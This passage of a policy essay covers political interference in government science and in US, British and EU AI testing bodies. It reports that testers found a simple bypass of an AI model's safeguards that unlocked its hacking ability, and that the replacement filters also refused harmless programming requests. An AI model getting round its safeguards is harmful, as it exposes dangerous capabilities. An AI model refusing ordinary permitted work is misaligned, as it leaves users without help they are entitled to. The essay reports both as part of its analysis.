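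The same arrangement limits what a president can gain by replacing the commissioner. Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that no evidence of manipulation has emerged and that the bureau has kept publishing bad news, including job losses in some months. On 7 August 2026 the bureau announced the largest downward revisions since the ones over which McEntarfer lost her job. A few hours later the Senate confirmed her successor, the career economist Brett Matsumoto.

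The dismissal therefore does not appear to have changed the numbers, but it may have done harm that would not appear in them. Private economists began to worry about whether they could trust the bureau's data. The heads of other agencies also learned that an unwelcome figure could end their careers, and many of them have more control over their findings than McEntarfer had.

### Budgets and deadlines

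Lack of money has had a clearer effect on the bureau's statistics. Mutikani describes years of inadequate funding under both parties, followed by the layoffs and resignations of 2025. By the start of 2026, more than a third of the bureau's senior positions were vacant. The bureau had cut the sample of prices for its main inflation measure and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown also prevented it from collecting the data for October 2025, so for the first time it published no unemployment rate for a month.

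Cuts like these make a figure less precise without pushing it in a chosen direction. If an agency shrinks a random sample by a quarter, the margin of error grows by about 15%. Less precise first estimates can lead to larger revisions, which a politician can present as incompetence or fraud.

Deadlines can also make findings less reliable, even when no one asks for a particular answer. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which in return aims to decide on most applications by a deadline, at first 12 months for ordinary drugs and 6 for urgent ones. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that the FDA's approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadline. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline as for drugs approved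 at other times.

Few drugs are withdrawn, so the estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed some of the data, and the journal printed a correction. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. The FDA did not assign drugs to early or late approval at random, so part of the difference may come from harder cases taking longer to review. Even so, the bunching shows that the deadline changed when the FDA made its decisions. The researchers argue that reviewers cut short their final deliberations to meet it.

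### The defaults behind chemical assessments

Officials can influence findings more by changing default assumptions than by cutting budgets, because changing one assumption can move many findings in the same direction. Trump used an executive order to make the nuclear regulator reconsider its linear model of radiation risk. Then, in April 2026, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi, 2026), a memo from the EPA's deputy administrator to the agency's offices, changed who assesses the toxicity of chemicals.

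That work had belonged to the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), a programme the EPA set up in 1985. IRIS carried out the first two of the Red Book's four steps, hazard identification and dose-response assessment, and produced more than 500 assessments. From 1996 its scientists worked in the EPA's research office, away from the staff who write regulations. According to ProPublica, a news organisation that obtained the memo, the EPA kept the two groups apart to protect the science from industry.

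Fotouhi gave the work to the offices that write the regulations. He told them to review past decisions that relied on IRIS, and encouraged outside users to do the same. He also announced a disclaimer for the IRIS website, warning that its values are not necessarily meant as regulatory limits. The existing assessments stay public, and an office may still use one it considers fit for its purpose. Miranda Bogen therefore overstates the memo in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* by describing it as an instruction to stop using IRIS. But ProPublica reports that the EPA had already reassigned most of the programme's scientists, so IRIS had in effect closed.

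Fotouhi's main argument resembles that of critics of the value-free ideal. He pointed out that toxicity assessments involve "science policy judgments", such as which dose-response curve to use, how large a safety margin to leave and which population to protect. In his view, the offices that apply each law should make these judgments, because they know what the law requires.

He also objected to stacking one cautious assumption on another. If an assessor makes four cautious choices and each lowers the "safe" level tenfold, the final figure is 10,000 times lower. His example was ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment. Critics had complained that the IRIS value for it was at least 10,000 times below the level that occurs naturally in the human body. The EPA had calculated that two choices alone, the dose-response model and the use of a statistical upper limit, made the value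 up to five times stricter. Without them, an estimate of 10 extra cancers from a given exposure could fall to as few as 2.

The comparison with natural levels is weaker than it sounds. Regulators often look for the exposure that adds a risk as small as one in a million, and the body's own ethylene oxide could carry a larger risk that no one could detect. The fivefold difference, however, is a fair subject for political argument. An assessor who uses an upper limit chooses to risk overstating a danger to avoid understating it, and an elected government may prefer a figure from the middle of the range.

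But Fotouhi did not replace the old defaults with new ones. Each office will now make these judgments for its own purposes, so two offices may publish different risks for the same chemical, as four federal agencies did in the 1970s. An office will also find it easier to make lenient assumptions about one company's product and strict ones about another's, which the Red Book's uniform guidelines were meant to prevent. Outsiders may find it hard to check whether an office does this, because Fotouhi left each office to decide how to make its assessments available.

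Fotouhi, who wrote the memo, was a lawyer for companies accused of toxic pollution before he joined the government. ProPublica found that his clients had included Medline, which uses ethylene oxide. The EPA replied that he had met all his ethical obligations, and that any change to a permit or standard would still go through a public process. His past work does not make his argument wrong, and independent scientists had also criticised IRIS. More than a decade ago the National Academies complained about the organisation, length and clarity of its reviews, though they later found "significant progress".

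### A report edited overnight

Officials can also misreport what experts agreed to without changing the finding itself. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion in April 2010, President Barack Obama asked the Interior Department to recommend safety improvements for offshore drilling. Seven experts suggested by the National Academy of Engineering, along with other outside specialists, reviewed the department's 22 safety recommendations. Nobody asked them to review the six-month halt to deepwater drilling, which Obama and Interior Secretary Ken Salazar decided on separately.

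When the report came out on 27 May, its executive summary recommended the six-month halt. The next paragraph said that the seven experts had peer-reviewed "the recommendations contained in this report". Most readers would have concluded that the experts supported the halt.

The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Federal Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010) traces the change through emails. At 11:38 pm on 26 May, the department sent the White House a draft that discussed the drilling moratorium on the first page and peer review on the second, directly after the list of safety recommendations. At 2:13 am, the White House returned a version with the sentence about peer review moved to follow the discussion of the moratorium. The staff of Carol Browner, Obama's adviser on energy and climate and a former head of the EPA, made the edit.

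Several reviewers wrote to Louisiana's governor and senators to say that they had not endorsed the halt, and the department apologised a week after publication. Officials blamed rushed editing. Two of the reviewers told the Inspector General that they accepted this explanation, and a third was inclined to accept it but said he did not know. It remains unclear whether the editing was meant to imply the reviewers' endorsement. The House Natural Resources Committee (2012), which Republicans then controlled, released emails from the lead investigators showing that they had not been able to get every document that might have been relevant, or to interview the White House staff who edited the summary.

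Officials can also withhold a report, which takes even less effort than editing one. Scientists in the EPA's IRIS program finished an assessment of PFNA, one of the long-lasting "forever chemicals", in April 2025. A year later, the EPA was still refusing to publish it, according to ProPublica. Regulators elsewhere who would have used the assessment have to do without it.

### An open override

The Obama administration handled a dispute over emergency contraception differently. In 2011 the drug company Teva asked the FDA to let it sell Plan B One-Step, a pill that reduces the chance of pregnancy after unprotected sex, without a prescription to customers of any age. At the time, girls under 17 needed a prescription. The FDA's reviewers concluded that adolescents could use the pill safely and correctly without a doctor's help, and the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, agreed. On 7 December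 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered her to reject the application.

In *Statement from FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg, M.D. on Plan B One-Step*, Hamburg (2011) publicly set out the reviewers' findings, said that she agreed with them, and explained that the secretary had overruled her earlier that day.

Sebelius published her own reasons in *A Statement by U.S. Department of Health and Human Services Secretary Kathleen Sebelius*. She accepted that the drug was safe and effective when used appropriately. But she noted that about 10% of girls can become pregnant by the age of 11.1, and that Teva's studies of whether customers understood the label had not covered every age at which a girl might buy the pill. She concluded that the evidence was not good enough. Her conclusion rested partly on a factual claim about what the studies covered, which anyone could check, and partly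 on a judgment about how much evidence to demand. According to the argument from inductive risk, an elected government has a say in that judgment.

The override may still have been a bad judgment. In April 2013 a federal judge, Edward Korman, called it politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. That month, in response to a new application, the FDA approved sales without a prescription from the age of 15 (Gaffney, 2013, *FDA Approves Plan B for Additional Ages after Teva Provides New Data*).

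Korman could reach his ruling partly because the FDA's finding was on the record. Doctors and parents could also see that Sebelius had made the decision, and blame or thank her for it. But someone who read only the summary of the drilling report would have held the engineers partly responsible for a decision they had never reviewed.

### Self-censorship

Scientists who expect trouble may change their work before anyone tells them to. In 2003 the Republican congressman Pat Toomey tried to cancel five National Institutes of Health grants, some of them for work on sexual behaviour. Critics also drew up a list of 157 researchers whose grants they considered a waste of money. The institutes defended the grants, and nobody lost funding.

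In *The Chilling Effect* (2008), the sociologist Joanna Kempner studied how the dispute affected the scientists involved. She interviewed 30 of them and surveyed all 162, of whom 82 (51%) responded. About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and about a quarter had dropped whole topics. About a tenth said the dispute had made them more committed to their research.

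Scientists who had changed their behaviour may have been more willing to answer. But even if none of those who didn't answer had changed anything, about one in eight of the whole group would have given up a topic, which is a large effect for an attack that failed. More recent threats have been more serious. Inside Climate News reports that in the summer of 2025 at least two federal agencies put staff on leave for speaking out against the administration's cuts, and that some of them later lost their jobs.

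### How common interference is

Interference is much harder to measure across the whole government than in a single dispute, where Kempner could survey everyone involved. In 2018, during Trump's first term, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sent a survey to more than 63,000 scientists at 16 federal agencies. Its researchers' paper, *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020), found that perceived interference had increased at the EPA and the Fish and Wildlife Service, but not at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the FDA.

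One question in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS 2018 scientist survey raw frequency results* (2019) has about 4,150 answers, under 7% of the number of scientists contacted. More than a quarter of those answers came from NOAA, so a figure for "federal scientists" as a whole depends heavily on one agency.

The group repeated the survey in 2022, under President Joe Biden. Scientists generally reported more freedom from improper pressure by political appointees, though some fears remained, according to Government Executive (2023). The response was even smaller. PEER, an organisation that supports public employees who report wrongdoing, notes that only 1,828 of 46,616 scientists answered (just under 4%).

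So few people answered the surveys that the results can't show how common interference is. If 20% of those 1,828 people had reported it, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.8%, if nobody else had experienced any, to 97%, if everyone else had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't rule them out. Respondents also report what they perceive, and a scientist may mistake an ordinary policy disagreement for interference or fail to notice that a manager has changed a summary.

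Comparisons between agencies are more useful. If scientists had complained only because they disliked Trump, complaints should have risen at every agency. They rose at the EPA but not at the FDA, which suggests that something changed at the EPA itself, unless the kind of person who replied there had changed.

The Union of Concerned Scientists also counts "attacks on science". *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023) lists 98 in eight years under George W. Bush, 19 in eight years under Obama and 206 in Trump's first four-year term. The gap is too wide to dismiss, but the group's definition includes acts as different as altering data and stopping scientists from attending conferences. The totals also depend on what journalists and whistleblowers uncovered and on how hard the group looked.

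Individual cases, by contrast, don't show how often findings are changed. The Interior Department's emails show to the minute how the drilling summary changed, but nobody knows how many other summaries officials have reordered without an inspector reading their emails.

### Researchers' own leanings

Researchers can also reach very different findings when no official is interested in the result. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 158 researchers, working in 71 teams, used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams tried 1,253 statistical models, and their estimates of immigration's effect on support ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

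Before they began, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Teams that wanted tougher laws found a significant negative effect in 11.9% of their models, compared with 2.8% for teams that wanted more relaxed ones. The two groups' average estimates barely differed until Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' experience, size and academic disciplines, which produced a large gap. They traced about two thirds of that gap to combinations of five choices, such as whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by net arrivals each year. Other participants, who saw descriptions of the models but not the results or the teams' names, rated the moderate teams' designs highest.

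Only 9 of the 71 teams favoured tougher laws. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) argue that the result depends on how the study treated four teams. The study adjusted for discipline by giving each mix of disciplines its own baseline. If only one team has a particular mix, the baseline matches that team's own results, so the team has no influence on the comparison between political views. Four teams were in this position, and their 80 estimates went against the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding so that these teams counted, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they found no significant effect in 81 of the 84 models they tried.

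In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny making a coding error and stand by their conclusions. Their original study had reported an effect in 88% of 883 models, using the looser 10% significance level instead of 5%. The two pairs of researchers drew opposite conclusions from the same dataset because they disagreed about which models were reasonable.

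This study is therefore weak evidence that political views changed the teams' results. Even a real link would not prove that the views caused the differences, because nobody can assign political views to researchers at random. But neither side disputes that the estimates varied widely, even though no minister or company had asked any team for a particular answer.

Experiments that randomly assign a study's conclusion give better evidence of bias, and Borjas and Breznau describe two. In the first, psychologists each reviewed one of two manuscripts that were identical except for their conclusion about the well-being of student activists. Left-leaning reviewers rated the manuscript higher when it reported greater well-being among activists than among other students. In the second, Norwegian researchers rated the same study design higher when its conclusion supported left-liberal policies. Because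 the versions were assigned at random, the conclusion must have affected the ratings.

Those researchers were judging other people's work, but testers also have to judge their own results. An AI tester who expects models to be dangerous may search hard for a fault in the simulation when a model fails to carry out a simulated attack, but accept a success without checking. A tester who thinks the danger is exaggerated may do the reverse. Critics worry that officials may mute the findings of the US government's AI testing centre. Secure jobs and a guaranteed budget would make it harder for officials to do that, but they would not stop testers from checking unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones.

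## Political control of government AI testing bodies, 2023 to 2026

In three years, US officials have renamed the government's AI testing centre twice, removed a director within days of his arrival and told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. No available source shows that anyone altered a test result.

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023, at President Joe Biden's direction, and called it the AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and does not license products. Congress did not define the institute's duties in law, and developers let it test their models voluntarily. In late 2024 it published the results of tests it had run with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out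 that nobody in the government or at the AI companies had a legal duty to act on the institute's findings.

A new president can quickly change an office set up in this way. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, announced her departure in February 2025, shortly after Donald Trump returned to the White House. Fortune (2025) reported that the head of NIST had also left, and that neither NIST nor the institute had a permanent leader. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

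Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists CAISI's new tasks. It was to help companies develop voluntary security standards, sign testing agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and search foreign systems for backdoors (hidden ways in). CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September.

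This agenda still covered cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but CAISI was also supposed to resist what the administration saw as excessive regulation by other governments. That task suited a testing body badly, because a finding that a model is dangerous could strengthen the case for such regulation.

### A director removed and a notice deleted

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, but he lasted only four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the department's account that it picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. But sources told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, that the White House had abruptly asked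 Burns to resign, and some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk".

Burns's appointment raised a legitimate concern because he would have overseen tests of his former employers' models. But officials usually handle such conflicts by recusing themselves, and the department did not cite the conflict as its reason for replacing him. Whatever the motive, CAISI's staff learned that the White House could remove their director within a week. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

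In May, CAISI's notice of its new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI. Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* still listed all three companies among CAISI's partners in July, so CAISI apparently kept testing their models.

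### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It gives the main work to the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks; and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. They had 60 days to complete two tasks.

The first was to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. The wording leaves some doubt about whether "the determination" means setting the threshold or deciding which models cross it. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary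 Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), reads it as the power to designate models.

They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is "covered";
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access.

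The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public launch. A developer that wants its partners to have the model a month before everyone else might have to wait about two months to launch it publicly.

The order says that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, but that clause does not ban them. Another clause preserves departments' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

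The order does not name CAISI. The Commerce Department has a say in designing the benchmark and the framework, through the director of NIST, but the order does not list the department among those the NSA director consults about covered models. The benchmark covers only cyber skills, so it would not detect a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The Wall Street Journal reported that some administration officials thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

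### An instruction to stop publishing

A week after the signing, the same newspaper reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing models for use inside the government. In a letter of 26 June, the office of Ted Budd, a Republican senator, welcomed the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, because other researchers build on its findings.

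The halt was not complete. CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, and CAISI also reported on GLM-5.2 that month. Both models came from Chinese companies, and no official has publicly explained why these reports could appear. If officials allow CAISI to publish only on foreign models, the public record will mislead even if every report is accurate, because readers will learn about the weaknesses of Chinese models but not American ones. A drug company that publishes only its favourable trials creates the same kind of bias.

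### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The controls barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model, so the company switched both off for all its customers (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

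The government acted after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, five other companies testing the release also found the bypass, which gave access to Mythos's full hacking ability. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

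Both accounts could be true. More people can use a simple method, which supports the government's case. But a ban on Fable would achieve little if attackers could get comparable help from another model, which supports Anthropic's. The dispute therefore depended partly on how much more an attacker could do with an unlocked Fable than with the alternatives, which CAISI was well placed to measure.

CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic switched it off, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But in Transformer's account, CAISI played only a minor part. The decision emerged from a contest between people with influence over the president, including the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI adviser. Bessent and Cairncross had wanted security to count for more in model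 testing, while Sacks warned that an overzealous process could slow the industry down.

CAISI had a clearer role in ending the controls. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Fall holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at a summit abroad. Anthropic trained new filters, which it said blocked the reported techniques 99.9% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic also said that CAISI had stress-tested the filters. These tests may have persuaded officials that the models were safe enough, or they may have been used to justify a decision that others already wanted, since Bessent and Wiles were already pressing the Commerce Department to restore access.

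The department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future model releases, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". This approval is hard to distinguish from preclearance, which the June order had not authorised.

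OpenAI faced similar pressure without a formal order. At the government's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners before the full launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but he disliked "the government picking the customers".

### The unpublished framework

Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head. Earlier that month the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that the participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI.

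The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details when officials invited them to a briefing. CBS News found on 10 September that the White House still had not published the framework. Officials argued that tests related to national security could contain classified information. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reported that a spokesperson, when asked about the rest, said the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

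Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents the group's case that the executive branch now chooses, without any legislation, which companies may release their products and which customers may have them. On paper the framework is voluntary, so this overstates it. But Anthropic had lost the use of its best models for more than two weeks in June, and other developers could reasonably wonder what would happen if they declined to take part.

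The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then refused to hand over the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. A letter of 30 October said that the four agencies Protect Democracy had sued were withholding all 30 records they had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter:

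- The framework itself has seven pages and is dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, is the record that the government cites as covering its legal authority.
- The other 28 records, mostly emails, told AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government's grounds include national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, the confidentiality of companies' customer lists, and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds.

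The index alone shows that messages about trusted partners began on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. The government was therefore clearing customers for American AI companies before it had finished writing the rules for doing so.

### A third name and an informal line to the White House

In late September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of the order. Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

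The informal reporting to a White House office that the Associated Press described in November is hard to assess. The two former officials who disclosed it spoke anonymously, and the story does not name the office or explain what the reporting involves. Briefing the White House on finished tests would pose little risk to CAISSI's findings, but having to clear draft findings first would pose much more. Because the arrangement is informal, outsiders also have no written rule to hold officials to.

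### What officials touched

| Event | What it touched |
|---|---|
| New name and tasks, June 2025 | Agenda |
| Removal of Burns, April 2026 | Leadership, and through it possibly the agenda and findings |
| Deleted notice, May | Publication (of agreements, not of results) |
| Executive Order 14409, June | Agenda and decision |
| Instruction to stop publishing, June | Publication |
| Export controls, June | Decision |
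| Fall's resignation, July | Unclear, because nobody gave a reason |
| Unpublished framework, August to October | Publication (of the rules for testing and access) |
| Renaming to CAISSI, autumn | Name only, as far as anyone has reported |
| Informal reporting, November | Unclear; it could reach all four |

None of these events is a documented change to a finding.

This would be more reassuring if CAISI still published freely. The engineers whose names appeared in the 2010 drilling report could protest because they read the published version. If an official softened an unpublished assessment of an AI model, few people outside the government could notice. Developers see some results about their own models and might complain if CAISI exaggerated their faults or understated a rival's. AISI also tests many of the same models, which gives outsiders something to compare.

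Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered, but none from CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer because it has less money and fewer staff. Or it may have found some but been unwilling or unable to let the companies mention them.

### The arguments over closer control

Supporters of closer control can point out that knowledge of a model's hacking skills is itself dangerous. A government that learns early what a model can do has time to repair its own systems, and its spies may want to exploit the same weaknesses abroad. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the order's purpose as an "early look" at powerful models. Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, argues that this head start is worth keeping private, and that the science of testing is too immature for the framework to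 contain much worth hiding.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that the government should conceal details that would help an attacker, but objects to concealing the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. It argues that an official evaluation is meant to tell the public whether a developer's safety claims are true, which a secret evaluation cannot do.

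The critics have the stronger argument. Secrecy is justified for attack methods and the benchmark's tasks, but it is much harder to justify for the threshold. The order already allows the government to share its assessments with developers while the public sees nothing, even though developers have the strongest motive to keep their scores just below a known threshold. If testing methods are immature, outside criticism is one of the main ways to improve them.

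The democratic argument is stronger. Unlike CAISI's scientists, the president has a mandate to decide whether a model may go on sale, and he will take much of the blame if a model his administration allowed helps someone shut down a hospital. On this view, the Commerce Department was right to treat CAISI's tests as one consideration among several.

But voters can hold a president responsible only for decisions they can see. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that such consequential decisions should be explained in public. When Kathleen Sebelius overruled the Food and Drug Administration on emergency contraception, the reviewers' conclusion and her reasons were both public. With Fable 5, the public saw a ban and then an approval, but not what CAISI had found or how much risk officials had decided to accept.

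Secrecy also makes honest decisions look suspicious. When the government approves or blocks a model in secret, people may suspect that the White House is favoring or punishing the company. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon makes punishment a plausible motive but does not prove it, and the flaw that Amazon found gave officials a separate reason to act. A published assessment of the flaw would have helped whichever side was right.

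Some people also expect that being closer to the president would bring the testers more influence and money. CAISI had little of either. This year it received $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. It was free to reach its own conclusions in June, but the people who made the decision apparently gave them little attention. A testing body that reports to the White House might at least have its findings considered.

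The centre's funding has not yet grown with its influence. In November, after months of White House involvement, the Associated Press still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year. Influence also carries a risk, because officials and companies have more reason to pressure testers whose results can block a product's release.

### AISI

The British institute, AISI, is closer to the head of government than CAISI is, and it still publishes. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 AISI gained an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. AISI cannot block a model, but according to Transformer it works closely with other parts of government, including the National Cyber Security Centre, and appears to have more influence than CAISI.

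Britain's AISI also has far more money than CAISI. The Associated Press puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. The ratios differ mostly because the American money is counted differently. Eight times the $10 million from Congress is $80 million, and six times $15 million, which includes this year's half of the loan, is $90 million. Both ratios therefore imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. Transformer also says that AISI has more than three times as many staff.

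British ministers have changed AISI's agenda as well. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and told it to concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They said it would not focus on freedom of speech. On the same day the government announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. The American government made a similar name change four months later, and critics in both countries could say that their government had dropped harms it found politically awkward.

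The two bodies then diverged over publication. In 2026 AISI reported on Claude Mythos Preview in April, GPT-5.5 in May and its Zero Energy tests in December, each time naming American models and giving their success rates. These reports show that a government can keep close control of its testers and still let them publish alarming results, including some obtained under agreements with developers.

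However, AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute guarantees its independence, so a minister could tell it to stop publishing, as Cairncross told CAISI. British ministers may have less reason to give that order, because most of the leading models belong to American companies and a bad result seldom embarrasses a British one. AISI may be more tempted to avoid offending developers, because it depends on them for access to unreleased models.

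### The EU AI Office

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the EU AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models without relying on developers' voluntary cooperation. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

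The criteria are public, unlike the classified American threshold. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has high-impact capabilities, which bring stricter duties, and it requires the Commission to publish a list of the models subject to those duties. Computing power is a crude guide to danger, so a public threshold is not necessarily a good one, but anyone can examine it and argue that it is wrong.

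The Act also protects some experts. A scientific panel advises the office. Panel members must be independent of AI developers, publish their financial and other interests, and take instructions from nobody. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The Commission may then open an evaluation and can appoint panel members to carry it out.

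The office has much less independence. It is part of the Commission department for digital policy, which also promotes the European AI industry. The EU gave food risk assessment to a separate agency, but for AI the Commission selects the panel's experts, runs the office that evaluates models and decides what to do about the results. A commissioner who wanted to spare a company could not lawfully tell the experts to withhold an alert, but could ignore it, because the Act permits the Commission to act on alerts without requiring it to.

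## Legal and organisational protections for testers

A law bars members of the EU's scientific panel on AI from taking instructions. The staff of the American and British testing centres have no such law, so their freedom to report what they find depends on whoever is in office. Testers, statisticians and investigators in other fields have worked under stronger protections for decades, and their experience suggests which kinds of pressure each protection can stop.

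### A founding statute

A minister who sets up a testing body can usually abolish it. If a legislature sets it up by statute, only the legislature can abolish it, and the statute can also limit what officials may do to it.

In 1977 the US Congress created the Energy Information Administration, which publishes the government's energy statistics and forecasts. The agency is part of the Energy Department, but its founding law lets its head collect and analyse data, and publish technical reports, without any other official's approval. An energy secretary who wants to promote coal or solar power therefore cannot lawfully edit a forecast that shows it declining.

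The law does not protect the agency's budget or staff, so staff losses can stop a report even if no official objects to its contents. After many employees left in 2025, the agency cancelled that year's edition of its *International Energy Outlook* because too few people remained to write it.

### Protection from dismissal

A statute can also forbid the president to dismiss the head of a body except for certain reasons, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". An official with this protection can publish an unwelcome finding and keep the job. In the United States, this protection has mostly covered members of commissions. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1935 in a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection laws.

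In June 2026 the Court overruled that decision. President Trump had dismissed an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without relying on any of the reasons in the statute, and six of the nine justices held that he could. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The Constitution gives all executive power to the president.
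2. Officials who use that power use it on the president's behalf, so they must answer to the president.
3. They answer to the president only if the president can dismiss them at will.
4. The FTC uses executive power, because it issues binding rules, judges cases and sues companies.

The three dissenters objected that the Constitution does not mention dismissal, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

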